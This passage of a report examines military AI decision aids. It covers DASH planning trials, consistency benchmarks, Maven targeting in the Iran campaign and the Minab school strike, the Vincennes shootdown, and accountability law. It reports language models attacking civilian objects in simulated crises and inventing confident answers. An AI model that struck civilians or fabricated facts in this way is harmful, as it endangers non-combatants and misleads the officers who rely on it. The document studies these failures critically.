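The US Air Force has compared machine-drafted plans with those of its crews in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The Air Force reported that in the second experiment, in 2025, software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated about 30 times as many options as crews working without it. Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems within an hour. A Space Force general who described the work that September cautioned that not all of the machine-generated plans were completely viable.

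Later results looked much better. The Air Force said that 97 per cent of the best program's plans were viable and tactically valid, and that machines worked up to 90 per cent faster than traditional methods. Crews working by hand took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options met the same standard.

The speed advantage is too large for minor flaws in the method to explain. The 97 per cent figure deserves more caution because it is the score of the best of several programs. If six programs each produced workable plans 90 per cent of the time, and judges scored 30 plans from each, the highest of the six scores would average about 96 per cent through luck alone. To find out how good the top-scoring program is, testers have to try it again on new problems.

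The score also depends on the judges, since "tactically valid" is a matter of expert opinion. The Air Force, which wants software of this kind, organised the experiments and published the results. A more convincing trial would use several judges from outside the programme, without telling them which plans came from a machine, and report how often they disagreed. It would also examine why trained crews did so badly. If the problems or the equipment were unfamiliar, the crews' score of 48 per cent is a poor guide to how they perform in their usual work, and a program could beat it without being good enough for war.

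A large number of options creates a further difficulty. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. Even if 97 per cent are workable, nine of the 300 are not, and an officer with time to read only three depends on the program to rank good ones first. The share of workable plans among the first three would therefore be more useful to know than the share among all 300.

### Asking the same question twice

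A language model that gives good advice once may give different advice the next time. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth tested for this in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024). They presented five models with a simulated crisis, let them answer in their own words, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. All five were inconsistent enough to recommend substantially different actions. Some of this inconsistency comes from randomness in how models choose words, which users can turn down to zero. Even at zero, rewording a question without changing its meaning altered the answers, and for most of the models it could alter them more than the randomness did.

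Those models are long out of date, but the method remains useful because testers don't need to know which plan is best. They can still check whether two officers who describe the same situation in different words get the same advice. Some variation is harmless, since a human staff would also produce several reasonable plans, but it matters if one wording leads to advice to wait and another to advice to strike.

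In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a fuller set of measures for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. They divide reliability into four parts, which gives it a wider meaning than the engineers' definition, "without failure, under given conditions".

- Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
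- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when someone rewords the instructions or a tool it uses breaks down.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right.
- Safety is whether its failures, when they come, do limited harm.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 models and found that reliability had improved only slightly while average performance had risen much more. Newer models have come out since, but the finding still means that a buyer can't infer better reliability from better average performance.

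*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, developed from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The top five models scored between 96 and 98 per cent on a single try, but their average fell to 86 per cent when they also had to be right on repeated tries and on slightly altered versions. Nearly three-quarters of the mistakes were failures to perceive an image correctly, and giving a model longer to reason helped much less with these than with text. Military aids often use specialised models for imagery, so the exam doesn't measure them directly, but its results are a reason not to let a general-purpose model interpret a photograph by itself.

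The difference between the two scores depends on how errors are spread. Suppose a model is right 97 per cent of the time. If any question can go wrong on any try, its chance of answering one question correctly five times running is

0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86

A decision aid that gets 97 per cent of questions right on a single try may always fail on the same 3 per cent and get the rest right every time, or its failures may fall on different questions each time. The single-try score is the same in both cases.

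Random errors are much easier to correct than fixed ones. An officer could ask three times and accept the majority answer, which would reduce the error rate from 3 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. Asking again does not correct a fixed error, and three identical wrong answers may make the officer more confident. Voting also works only when answers can match, as with "tank" or "not a tank". Three different plans have no majority.

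Models' error rates depend heavily on the type of question. In a 2025 test that Kane and Chaudhry cite, leading models invented answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions, and to as many as 94 per cent of questions about things that don't exist. Models have improved since then, but an aid that produces precise coordinates in confident prose can still encourage automation bias, so testers need to measure its errors on the questions that officers will ask.

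### Legal limits and civilian harm

A decision aid can consistently recommend unlawful actions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, in 90 simulated crises set in three regions of the world. The models acted for the countries involved, choosing from a list of actions over several turns. Drinkall counted how often they attacked civilian objects, which the laws of war forbid, and objects with both civilian and military uses. Each strike was also given a simulated value for harm to civilians.

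In the simulations, all three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The average harm value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a short test would have made the models look more restrained than they were over a whole crisis.

This design can score part of a crisis plan without defining the correct move, which nobody can know. It counts any attack on a purely civilian object as wrong, whatever the rest of the plan. The harm value has no fixed right answer, because commanders have to decide how much risk to civilians a military gain justifies. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model is also a choice about acceptable legal and moral risk. An armed force that switches to another supplier's model could therefore change its tolerance for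 civilian deaths without intending to.

The study is weak evidence about Maven. It used ordinary public versions of models since replaced by newer ones, and the models acted as governments, with no officer to approve their choices. Drinkall himself says that the study does not predict how systems adapted for military use will behave. It does show that a supplier can run such a test before delivery, and that the results can differ by a factor of nearly four between models that seem similar in everyday use.

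### A thousand targets in a day

The Iran campaign, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury, is the largest published case of AI decision aids in use. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than twice the pace of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, says that the joint American and Israeli campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in that time. The number of targets generated can differ from the number struck, because forces may not strike every target a program proposes and can also strike targets that people chose years before. Stanley puts the total at 13,000 targets struck in 38 days.

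How long people could have spent on each target depends mostly on the number of reviewers, which none of these accounts gives. The table assumes that each target gets one review by one team, that the reviews are spread evenly over day and night, and that the teams on duty do nothing else. The last row uses a rate of 5,000 targets in one day, which Kane and Chaudhry take from a book about Maven.

| Pace | One target every | Time per target with 10 teams on duty | With 50 teams on duty |
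|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in 24 hours | 86 seconds | 14 minutes | 72 minutes |
| 13,000 in 38 days | 4.2 minutes | 42 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| 5,000 in 24 hours | 17 seconds | 3 minutes | 14 minutes |

If a careful review takes four hours, reviewing 1,000 targets a day would require about 167 teams working around the clock, and 5,000 would require more than 800. Actual reviews may have been longer than the table suggests, since planners can study fixed sites such as naval bases long before a war, or shorter, since the same people had other work. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review a target is "exceedingly small".

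At this scale, even rare errors become likely. If one strike in 1,000 hit the wrong kind of building, 13,000 strikes would include about 13 such mistakes. The rate would have to be about one in 19,000 for an even chance of no such mistakes in the whole campaign. By the rule for clean trials, testers would have to check about 56,000 targets without finding an error to show that rate with 95 per cent confidence.

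The Pentagon's figures measure how much the system and its users produced, not how often they made errors. SAGE's hours of uptime had the same limitation. The Pentagon's figures also don't show that the ranking was useful. By July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had reportedly told Washington that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in November.

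### The strike on the Minab school

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during classes. President Trump at first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks. The local prosecutor's final count is 156 dead, including 120 pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Other counts are higher.

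*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the most detailed account of how the school became a target, which comes from Bloomberg's interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2017, walls and separate entrances had apparently cut the school off from the base. A 2018 satellite image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

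A Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed the school as part of the compound, and Central Command took its coordinates from there. According to The Decoder, which cites press reports, an analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times after that, using imagery that was seven years old, but didn't update the entry.

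Human review failed in other ways too. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Under orders from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon had also cut about 90 per cent of the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the Minab site. Semafor points out that reviewers who had only the old information had little reason to doubt that the area was military. Comparing old and new satellite images would have given them a reason, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison.

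AI's role is harder to establish. Semafor's sources said AI was not at fault and blamed the humans who had compiled the target list. *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, a legal analysis from the Asser Institute, also judges that Claude was unlikely to have been the main cause. Officials cited by Bloomberg, however, listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with old intelligence and staff cuts. With Maven's help, staff had built and checked target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the file on Minab.

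These accounts are compatible. On the evidence so far, AI probably did not select the school as a target, and the wrong label was older than the software. But people seem to have checked less because they thought a program was checking for them. CNN's sources describe warnings that people ignored, while Bloomberg's describe a warning that never appeared. Both could be true if the ignored warnings came from a different program.

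Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. If so, Maven may have met its specification that day and still been unreliable in Borning's wider sense. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed.

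### What the inquiries found

A preliminary military assessment found the United States at fault within two weeks, and the Pentagon opened a formal investigation, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). The Pentagon assigned the investigation to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted a first version of the report in April, according to members of Congress cited by Egypt Independent. Central Command then kept the report. An official told KEYT that the delay came from the need to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers.

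In May Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections. The Pentagon had not released it by 26 November, so what the public knows of its findings comes from unnamed officials.

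In September the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran reported that the school was "clearly identifiable" and that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible.

Congress has had trouble getting basic facts. In a March letter quoted by Common Dreams, House Democrats asked Hegseth whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said he did not have enough detail to know whether a person always takes part in approving strikes, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*.

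### Changes proposed since Minab

Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-assisted decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Pentagon officials were much more enthusiastic at a conference six days later. Stanley called the 13,000 strikes "using AI at scale" and the result "magic on the battlefield". A Pentagon spokesperson told Bloomberg only that the Minab incident was still under investigation.

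Palantir's new function is a sensible response to the failure, and TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes civilian protection as a new focus for the company. The function's value depends on how often it misses out-of-date files and how often it flags sound ones, and a buyer should ask for both rates. Suppose 1 per cent of 13,000 target files are badly out of date, and the function flags 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the sound files. It would flag about 760 files, of which 117 would be out of date. Officers could then examine 760 files closely instead of skimming 13,000, but 13 out-of-date files would go unflagged. If officers treat the absence of a flag as proof that a file is sound, they will repeat the mistake that Bloomberg's officials described.

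Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the result of a strike afterwards. Such checks would show how many of the targets struck were wrong, which the campaign's published figures omit, and whether each new version of an aid makes mistakes more or less often than the one before. Lewis added that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them.

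In July, three House members from both parties introduced a bill that would require human oversight or approval for any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), it would also make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. But the database that listed the Minab school as a military site was not AI, so a commander who checked it would have wrongly confirmed the target. Requiring recent evidence, such as a new image of every building on the target list, would have been more likely to save the school.

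## Whose failure is it when an automated function goes wrong?

After the strike on the Minab school, Palantir said it was not responsible for the data in Maven, some officials blamed the people who had compiled the target list, and others blamed overreliance on AI. Part of this disagreement is about whether Maven was meant only to present the official target file, or to help officers strike military targets and spare everyone else.

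Accountability is the duty of an identified person or body to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. A person can be accountable without being at fault, as when a ship's captain must answer for a collision that happened while he was asleep. A definition of reliability determines what counts as a machine failure, and so whose work investigators examine first, but it does not settle who is accountable or who is at fault.

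### One shot under four definitions

Suppose a battery of interceptors defends a port. In automatic mode, its program fires at any track it labels hostile unless the operator vetoes the shot within ten seconds. The specification requires the program to label an aircraft hostile if it flies low and fast towards the port and does not answer a coded challenge. The makers designed and tested the battery for open coasts at least 100 kilometres from a civilian airport. A regional commander who is short of batteries has moved it to this port, 20 kilometres from a civilian airport, and ordered automatic mode. One night an air ambulance with a broken transponder approaches at low altitude. The program labels it hostile within a second, the operator is busy with another track, and the missile kills four people.

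| If "reliable" means | Did the machine fail? | Who has to answer first | That person's best defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting the specification | No | The operator, or the author of the labelling rule | Ten seconds was too short, or nobody mentioned broken transponders |
| Staying within its operating domain | No, but the commander used it outside its domain | The commander | Nobody explained the 100-kilometre limit |
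| Doing no worse than people | One error cannot show it | The official who accepted the error rate | Human crews would have killed more people |
| Producing the intended outcome | Yes | Makers, rule's author, commander and operator together | Each controlled only part of what happened |

If reliability means meeting the specification, the makers of a system that met it are not to blame. Blame then falls on the operator, the last person who could have stopped the missile, or on whoever wrote the labelling rule. The operator is much easier to identify, because his name is on the list of who was on watch, while a committee may have written the rule ten years earlier.

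Under the operating-domain definition, the commander's share of the failure depends on what he knew. If the makers clearly warned him of the 100-kilometre limit, he took a known risk, perhaps for good reasons. If they wrote only that the battery was unsuitable "near" airports, they made the same mistake as the Patriot project office, which warned of "very long run times" without giving a number.

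Comparing the program with human crews means comparing averages. If crews working by hand would have shot down two such aircraft a year and the program shoots down one, the program does better. Someone still has to explain the deaths to four families, and the natural choice is the official who decided that one a year was acceptable.

Judging failure by the intended outcome makes all four contributors responsible. This seems fairer, but it does not settle how much responsibility each should bear, and each can blame the other three.

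The definitions lead to different conclusions here because the program did what its specification required. If the air ambulance had answered the challenge and the program had ignored the reply, the makers would be responsible under the specification as well. A supplier therefore has reason to prefer a contract that defines reliability by the specification, while a commander may prefer one that defines it by the outcome. They would do better to agree on a definition before an accident, when neither knows which one will help them.

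### Seven minutes over the Persian Gulf

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the data recorded by the ship's Aegis system with what the crew remembered, and the two often disagree.

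The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Aegis detected it 47 nautical miles away, heading for the ship, and an operator labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy". The airliner's transponder was answering in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use.

About three minutes later, the sailor in charge of identification reported a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had selected the airliner on his screen, but his equipment was still set to receive replies from the area around Bandar Abbas. The reception area did not follow the selected aircraft, so he had to move it by hand, and he did not do so for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty thought the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there, since the weather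 that day carried radio signals unusually far. Aegis itself never linked a Mode II reply to the airliner.

Another crew member tagged the track "F-14" on the large screens in front of the captain, Will Rogers. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers, who was concentrating on the gunboats, raised a hand to acknowledge him. The crew repeatedly warned the aircraft by radio, on military and civilian distress frequencies, but got no answer. Fogarty judged that the pilot was probably not listening to the civilian frequency, and that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for.

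Rogers had intended to fire at 20 miles but waited, partly because the aircraft was not using the kind of radar a fighter carries. Then, when the aircraft was between 15 and 12 miles away, the sailor who coordinated tactical information began calling out that it was descending.

| Distance (nautical miles) | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported or later recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | Mode III reply, code 6760 | "Unknown-assumed enemy" |
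| 34 | Mode III only; 6,160 feet and climbing | A Mode II reply and a "possible F-14" |
| 16 | 11,230 feet and climbing, 371 knots | About 11,000 feet |
| 12 | 12,370 feet and climbing, 380 knots | Losing altitude and gaining speed |
| 10, at launch | 12,950 feet and climbing, 385 knots | Several recalled 7,000 to 8,000 feet; one recalled 445 knots |

The missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, inside its assigned air corridor. Several of the ship's crew remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The airliner passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit it, as it fell towards the sea.

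Rogers made his decision about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat. Navy medical specialists suggested that the tactical coordinator, convinced that he was watching an F-14, had unconsciously made the data fit that belief, which they called "scenario fulfillment".

A second American warship, the frigate USS Sides, was about 18 miles away. Its captain saw the same aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as a flight carrying pilgrims. Their judgments are evidence that the aircraft could have been assessed correctly, although the Sides was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not flying straight at it.

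### "Functioned as designed"

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had performed excellently and "functioned as designed". He wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information in the system. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed that the system had worked as designed, and added that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify aircraft types. Kahn and colleagues therefore overstate what Aegis did when they say that it correctly identified an airliner and the crew overruled it. Aegis recorded the aircraft's altitude and transponder code correctly, but people had to work out what kind of aircraft it was.

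In the official inquiry, Fogarty also found no negligent or culpable conduct by anyone in the Navy, and said that Iran shared responsibility for letting an airliner fly close to a battle. Crowe held Iran principally responsible. But General George Crist, who headed Central Command, sent the air-warfare officer beside Rogers a letter of censure for passing on the altitude reports without checking them. Crowe advised against it, and the defense secretary, Frank Carlucci, had it withdrawn.

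Early leaks had blamed the sailors who misread the radar data, according to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*. When the full findings came out, the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported that many critics of the Navy's shipbuilding were disappointed to see so little fault found with the $570 million system. The same paper's *Tragedy Without Blame* noted that others doubted whether every decision on the ship had been prudent, and that the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee planned a separate investigation.

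Fogarty's own report contains the best evidence against the design. He called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft in the Gulf had no hostile intent, but the large screens Rogers used could not show it in real time. Someone had to read it from a small console display and say it over a crowded voice line. Fogarty thought the coordinator might have read out the distance, which falls as an aircraft approaches, and that others might have mistaken it for altitude.

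Rogers had divided the work in a way that made such a mistake harder to catch. For operations in the Gulf, he had moved his best air-warfare officer to the seat beside him, where the officer also had to report to headquarters by radio. A less experienced officer took over the post whose holder would normally have coordinated the ship's air defence. Crist thought that this had removed a second check on the information, but that Rogers could not have foreseen it.

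Crist made the strongest case against blaming the display. The air-warfare officer had the correct altitude on a console in front of him, and a glance would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. That makes his omission serious, but it also means that an airliner's safety depended on one busy man looking at a small readout during a battle, in the last 100 seconds or so before the ship fired. To make such an omission less likely to matter, Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and equipment that keeps receiving signals from whichever aircraft the operator has selected. Crowe also wanted the captain to have a way to separate crucial information from the rest.

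It is uncertain how much the altitude reports affected the outcome. Crowe doubted that they were decisive, since an unidentified aircraft was still flying toward the ship without answering. Crist thought the last report might have been pivotal.

The official verdict makes most sense if reliability means meeting the specification. By that standard, Aegis measured and displayed what it was supposed to, so the error was the crew's. The investigators did not ask who had approved large screens that did not show altitude, or why.

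Under the operating-domain definition, responsibility falls on more senior people. Fogarty observed that the Navy's tools for telling hostile aircraft from friendly ones were meant mainly for the open ocean. The Vincennes was close to an airport, in a region where air corridors covered at least half of the navigable water. Crowe acknowledged that working near an airfield could severely erode the system's advantages, but called this "not the fault of the system but geography". But American commanders sent the ship there, on such short notice that it missed two exercises that normally prepared ships for the region. Crowe strongly endorsed sending an Aegis cruiser because it offered the best defence against Iran's Silkworm anti-ship missiles. He may well have been right, but he also noted that the investigation had not focused on that decision.

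If reliability means achieving the intended outcome, the ship, its equipment and the people who sent it all failed together, because the aim was to protect shipping without killing airline passengers. Whether a system is judged to have worked also depends on what counts as part of it. In 1980, Senators Hart and Goldwater counted officers as part of the warning system, which had therefore worked, because the officers' good judgment made up for a broken chip. In 1988, Fogarty judged the equipment separately from the crew, so by his definition the system had worked despite the crew's mistakes.

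### Many hands

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers that can leave nobody accountable when a computer system causes harm. Many people contribute to a system, so no single person seems to have caused the harm. People treat bugs as inevitable, which makes the harm look like bad luck. They also blame the computer itself. Companies claim ownership of software while refusing liability for what it does.

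The first barrier, which she called the problem of "many hands", closely fits the Vincennes case. Engineers designed the screens and the listening equipment, naval officials accepted them, and other officers shortened the ship's preparation. Rogers rearranged the watch, one sailor reported a false reply, and another reported a false descent. Air traffic controllers at Bandar Abbas did not warn the airliner about the battle. None of these people could have brought down the airliner alone, but 290 people might have lived if any one of them had acted differently.

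When many people contribute to a failure, each is no less responsible for their own part. An engineer who left altitude off the large screens can explain that decision whether or not a sailor later misread a number. Investigators miss this if they look for one cause and stop when they find an error near the end of the sequence of events.

The bug at Dhahran could easily have served as an excuse, with the rounding error treated as bad luck, although the project office had the data to predict it. On the Vincennes, investigators found no malfunction, and the absence of a bug protected the designers. The equipment did not follow the selected aircraft, whether by deliberate design or by oversight, and a person could have answered for it either way. Blaming the computer was hardly a barrier in this case, since the Navy defended the computer from the start. The fourth barrier became a matter for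 the courts when relatives of some of the dead sued the United States and companies that had helped to build Aegis.

### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that nobody could fairly be blamed for some of the harms caused by machines that learn. People normally hold someone responsible for a machine's behaviour only if that person could know what it would do and control it. A machine that learns from experience changes its own behaviour after it leaves the factory, so its makers and operators can no longer predict what it will do.

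Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He asked who would be to blame if an autonomous weapon deliberately bombed soldiers who had surrendered. He argued that the programmers could not fairly be blamed, because they cannot control a machine built to make its own choices and may have warned that it could choose wrong targets. The commanding officer would not have chosen the target, and the machine could not be punished in any meaningful sense. Since Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

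The Vincennes is a poor example of the responsibility gap. Aegis did not learn, its designers knew how it worked, and Fogarty's team could reconstruct much of what happened second by second. People made the decisive mistakes, and a person turned the firing key. Nobody bore any formal consequences, which shows that an armed force can fail to hold anyone accountable even when there is no responsibility gap.

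Drinkall extends the term "responsibility gap" to AI decision support in command and control, where sharing work between people and machines may obscure who is responsible. This is closer to the problem of many hands than to Matthias's original argument. When an officer approves a target that a language model ranked first, both the officer and the person who chose the model contributed to the decision, but it is hard to determine how much each contributed.

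Matthias's argument would be stronger if a trained program had labelled Flight 655 an F-14 and nobody could explain why. But people can often predict how frequently a machine will make errors even when they can't predict the next one. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the air traffic centre in Oman during one week that July. If a program had mislabelled one airliner in 10,000 in tests and then had to label all those flights, anyone who switched it on could expect a mistake about every six weeks, without knowing which flight it would mislabel.

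The most direct reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that the person who chooses to deploy an unpredictable machine is responsible for the result, because the choice was voluntary and the unpredictability was a known reason against it. Similarly, a gunner who fires into a town is to blame even though nobody could say which house the shell would hit.

The reply works well when the person deploying the machine knows its error rate and has an alternative. It works less well for a watch officer who inherits a system that headquarters ordered into automatic mode, or for a commander whose supplier overstated its test results. In those cases, responsibility should move to whoever made the choice or supplied the false figures. This still leaves no gap in responsibility, but investigators have to follow the decision upwards to find the right person. The inquiry into the Vincennes largely did not do this.

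In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a person of sufficiently high standing could agree beforehand to take responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does, even without causing the particular harm. They called this "blank check" responsibility. It would give at least one powerful person a strong reason to read the test reports. However, agreeing to take responsibility does not enable someone to prevent mistakes, and an ambitious officer might sign for a system without understanding it. The arrangement seems fair only if the person can also refuse to deploy the system or withdraw it later.

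### The person nearest the machine

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) examined several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage that followed. She found that people may hold someone responsible who had limited control over the system, and this worried her more than the possibility that nobody would take the blame. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnographic research, explains that the name refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

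The early reports about the Vincennes fit this pattern. Leaks blamed overwrought sailors rather than the machine, although the sailors had no say over where altitude appeared and could not make the listening equipment follow an aircraft automatically. The final report fits less well. It attributed the error mainly to stress and confusion among the crew, but its reviewers then withdrew the only censure, so none of the crew was punished.

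The crew also controlled a great deal. Rogers decided when to fire, and the air-warfare officer could have looked at his own console. Elish's idea would be misused if it excused everyone who works with an automated system. It is most convincing where the operator had little time or information, as with the Patriot crew who shot down a British Tornado in 2003 after their computer mislabelled the aircraft.

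Feigh and Pritchett hold that someone responsible for an outcome also needs authority over what produces it. By that test, the air-warfare officer should answer for not checking a number he could see, the designers for making it so easy to miss, and senior commanders for sending the ship into crowded airspace with tools meant for the open ocean. The hypothetical operator at the port, who had ten seconds and two tracks to watch, should answer for very little.

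### Named people in Britain

British policy comes close to applying this test. In JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence states that the behaviour of AI systems is "not solely the responsibility of the operator or the duty holder". Senior managers must make sure that someone is clearly responsible for each factor that contributes to the outcome, such as whether the training data are correct. For every agreed use, they must also record where people exercise control and who is ultimately responsible and accountable. If the use changes, they must check all this again.

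Each of the ministry's main organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. When a system passes from developers to users, the developers' officer must ensure that the receiving organisation has proper arrangements for accountability. The receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk. This resembles Champagne and Tonkens's proposal, except that the officer accepts a described risk rather than an open-ended one. The ministry also requires teams to analyse how work is divided between people and AI at every level of autonomy, so that no "accountability gap" remains.

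The ministry's rules are easy to apply to the Vincennes, although the ministry did not have systems like the Aegis of 1988 in mind. Someone would have been accountable for the design of the display. The move from the open ocean to the Gulf would have counted as a change of use and required a new check on who was responsible for what. Rogers changed who did which task when he rearranged the watch, which might also have prompted a new analysis. These steps could have exposed the missing altitude display months earlier, though they would not have guaranteed a better decision in the last minute.

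A weakness of the British approach is that a project could list 40 responsible people, each with a small task, and so reproduce the problem of many hands. The requirement to say who is ultimately responsible helps, but the ministry leaves organisations to design most of the roles themselves. It also does not specify in the directive what should happen to a named person whose part of the work fails.

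Naming the people responsible for an automated function is of limited use without records of what they did. Fogarty's team could recover most operators' actions from the ship's tapes, but not what Rogers, his air-warfare officer or his tactical action officer had done at their own consoles. The team therefore had less evidence of what these three had looked at than it had for other operators, although they had the most authority over the shot. An armed force that wants to hold commanders to account for automated functions should record their displays as carefully as the machine's output.

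### Commanders and agency heads in the United States

In NSPM-11, the White House puts responsibility on fewer people. Commanders, directors and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable" for meeting, at every level of command, obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. CADE's *White House directs faster AI adoption across US national security agencies* likewise describes the duty as complying with legal and constitutional requirements. That duty does not clearly cover a lawful system that mistakes an airliner for a fighter.

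The memorandum places its requirement for reliable AI on the "national security enterprise" as a whole rather than on a named person. It defines "AI incident response" to include recovery from technical malfunctions, but none of its published orders uses the term. A classified annex or later guidance may fill these gaps. The memorandum describes an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" that runs from elected leaders to the people who carry out a mission. Software suppliers and the engineers who write requirements are not part of that chain.

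Concentrating responsibility in the commander has advantages. The commander cannot shift the blame to 39 other people, and the public can find out who held the post. Military organisations already work this way, so officers know what it means. But a commander sees very little of how a trained model came to behave as it does. If investigators look no further than the commander, they make the same mistake as the early reports on the Vincennes, only with someone of higher rank.

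The two approaches could work together. One commander would answer for the decision to use a system in a particular place and mode, while named engineers, testers and buyers would answer for the information the commander relied on. In the hypothetical port example, the commander would have to explain why he moved the battery, and a named person at the supplier would have to show that the commander had been told about the 100-kilometre limit clearly enough to act on it.

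The government also needs to name the people responsible on its own side. Under NSPM-11, suppliers need government approval for material changes, so officials control when a correction arrives. If a supplier finds a dangerous fault and the government takes three weeks to approve the repair, the officials who delayed it should answer for what happens in those weeks.

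## What does the law do when an automated function fails?

A court cannot spread blame as freely as an inquiry can, because it needs a defendant, a rule that the defendant broke and often proof of what the defendant knew. The same test report can therefore be decisive in one case and irrelevant in another.

### Reviewing the weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review new weapons before using them. A state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon has reviewed new weapons under its own rules since 1974.

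Reliability matters to the review because the protocol also forbids attacks with weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target. A missile whose program often mistakes buses for tanks may be banned in a city but lawful in an empty desert. Wood and colleagues observe that whether a system's use is permissible usually depends more on the setting and the limits on its use than on the system itself. Reviewers therefore need error rates for each setting. The protocol sets no maximum error rate. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result.

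Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 requires legal review of decision aids. On a narrow reading, a program that ranks targets is no more a weapon than a map is, because it doesn't injure anyone itself. On a wider reading, "means or method of warfare" includes whatever shapes the way forces choose and attack targets. Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law, argued for the wider reading in 2020. That reading fits the danger better, because one error in a targeting program can affect hundreds of strikes. But it needs a limit, because otherwise lawyers would have to review even weather forecasts. A workable test might be whether officers are likely to order an attack based on the program's output.

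### Checking the target

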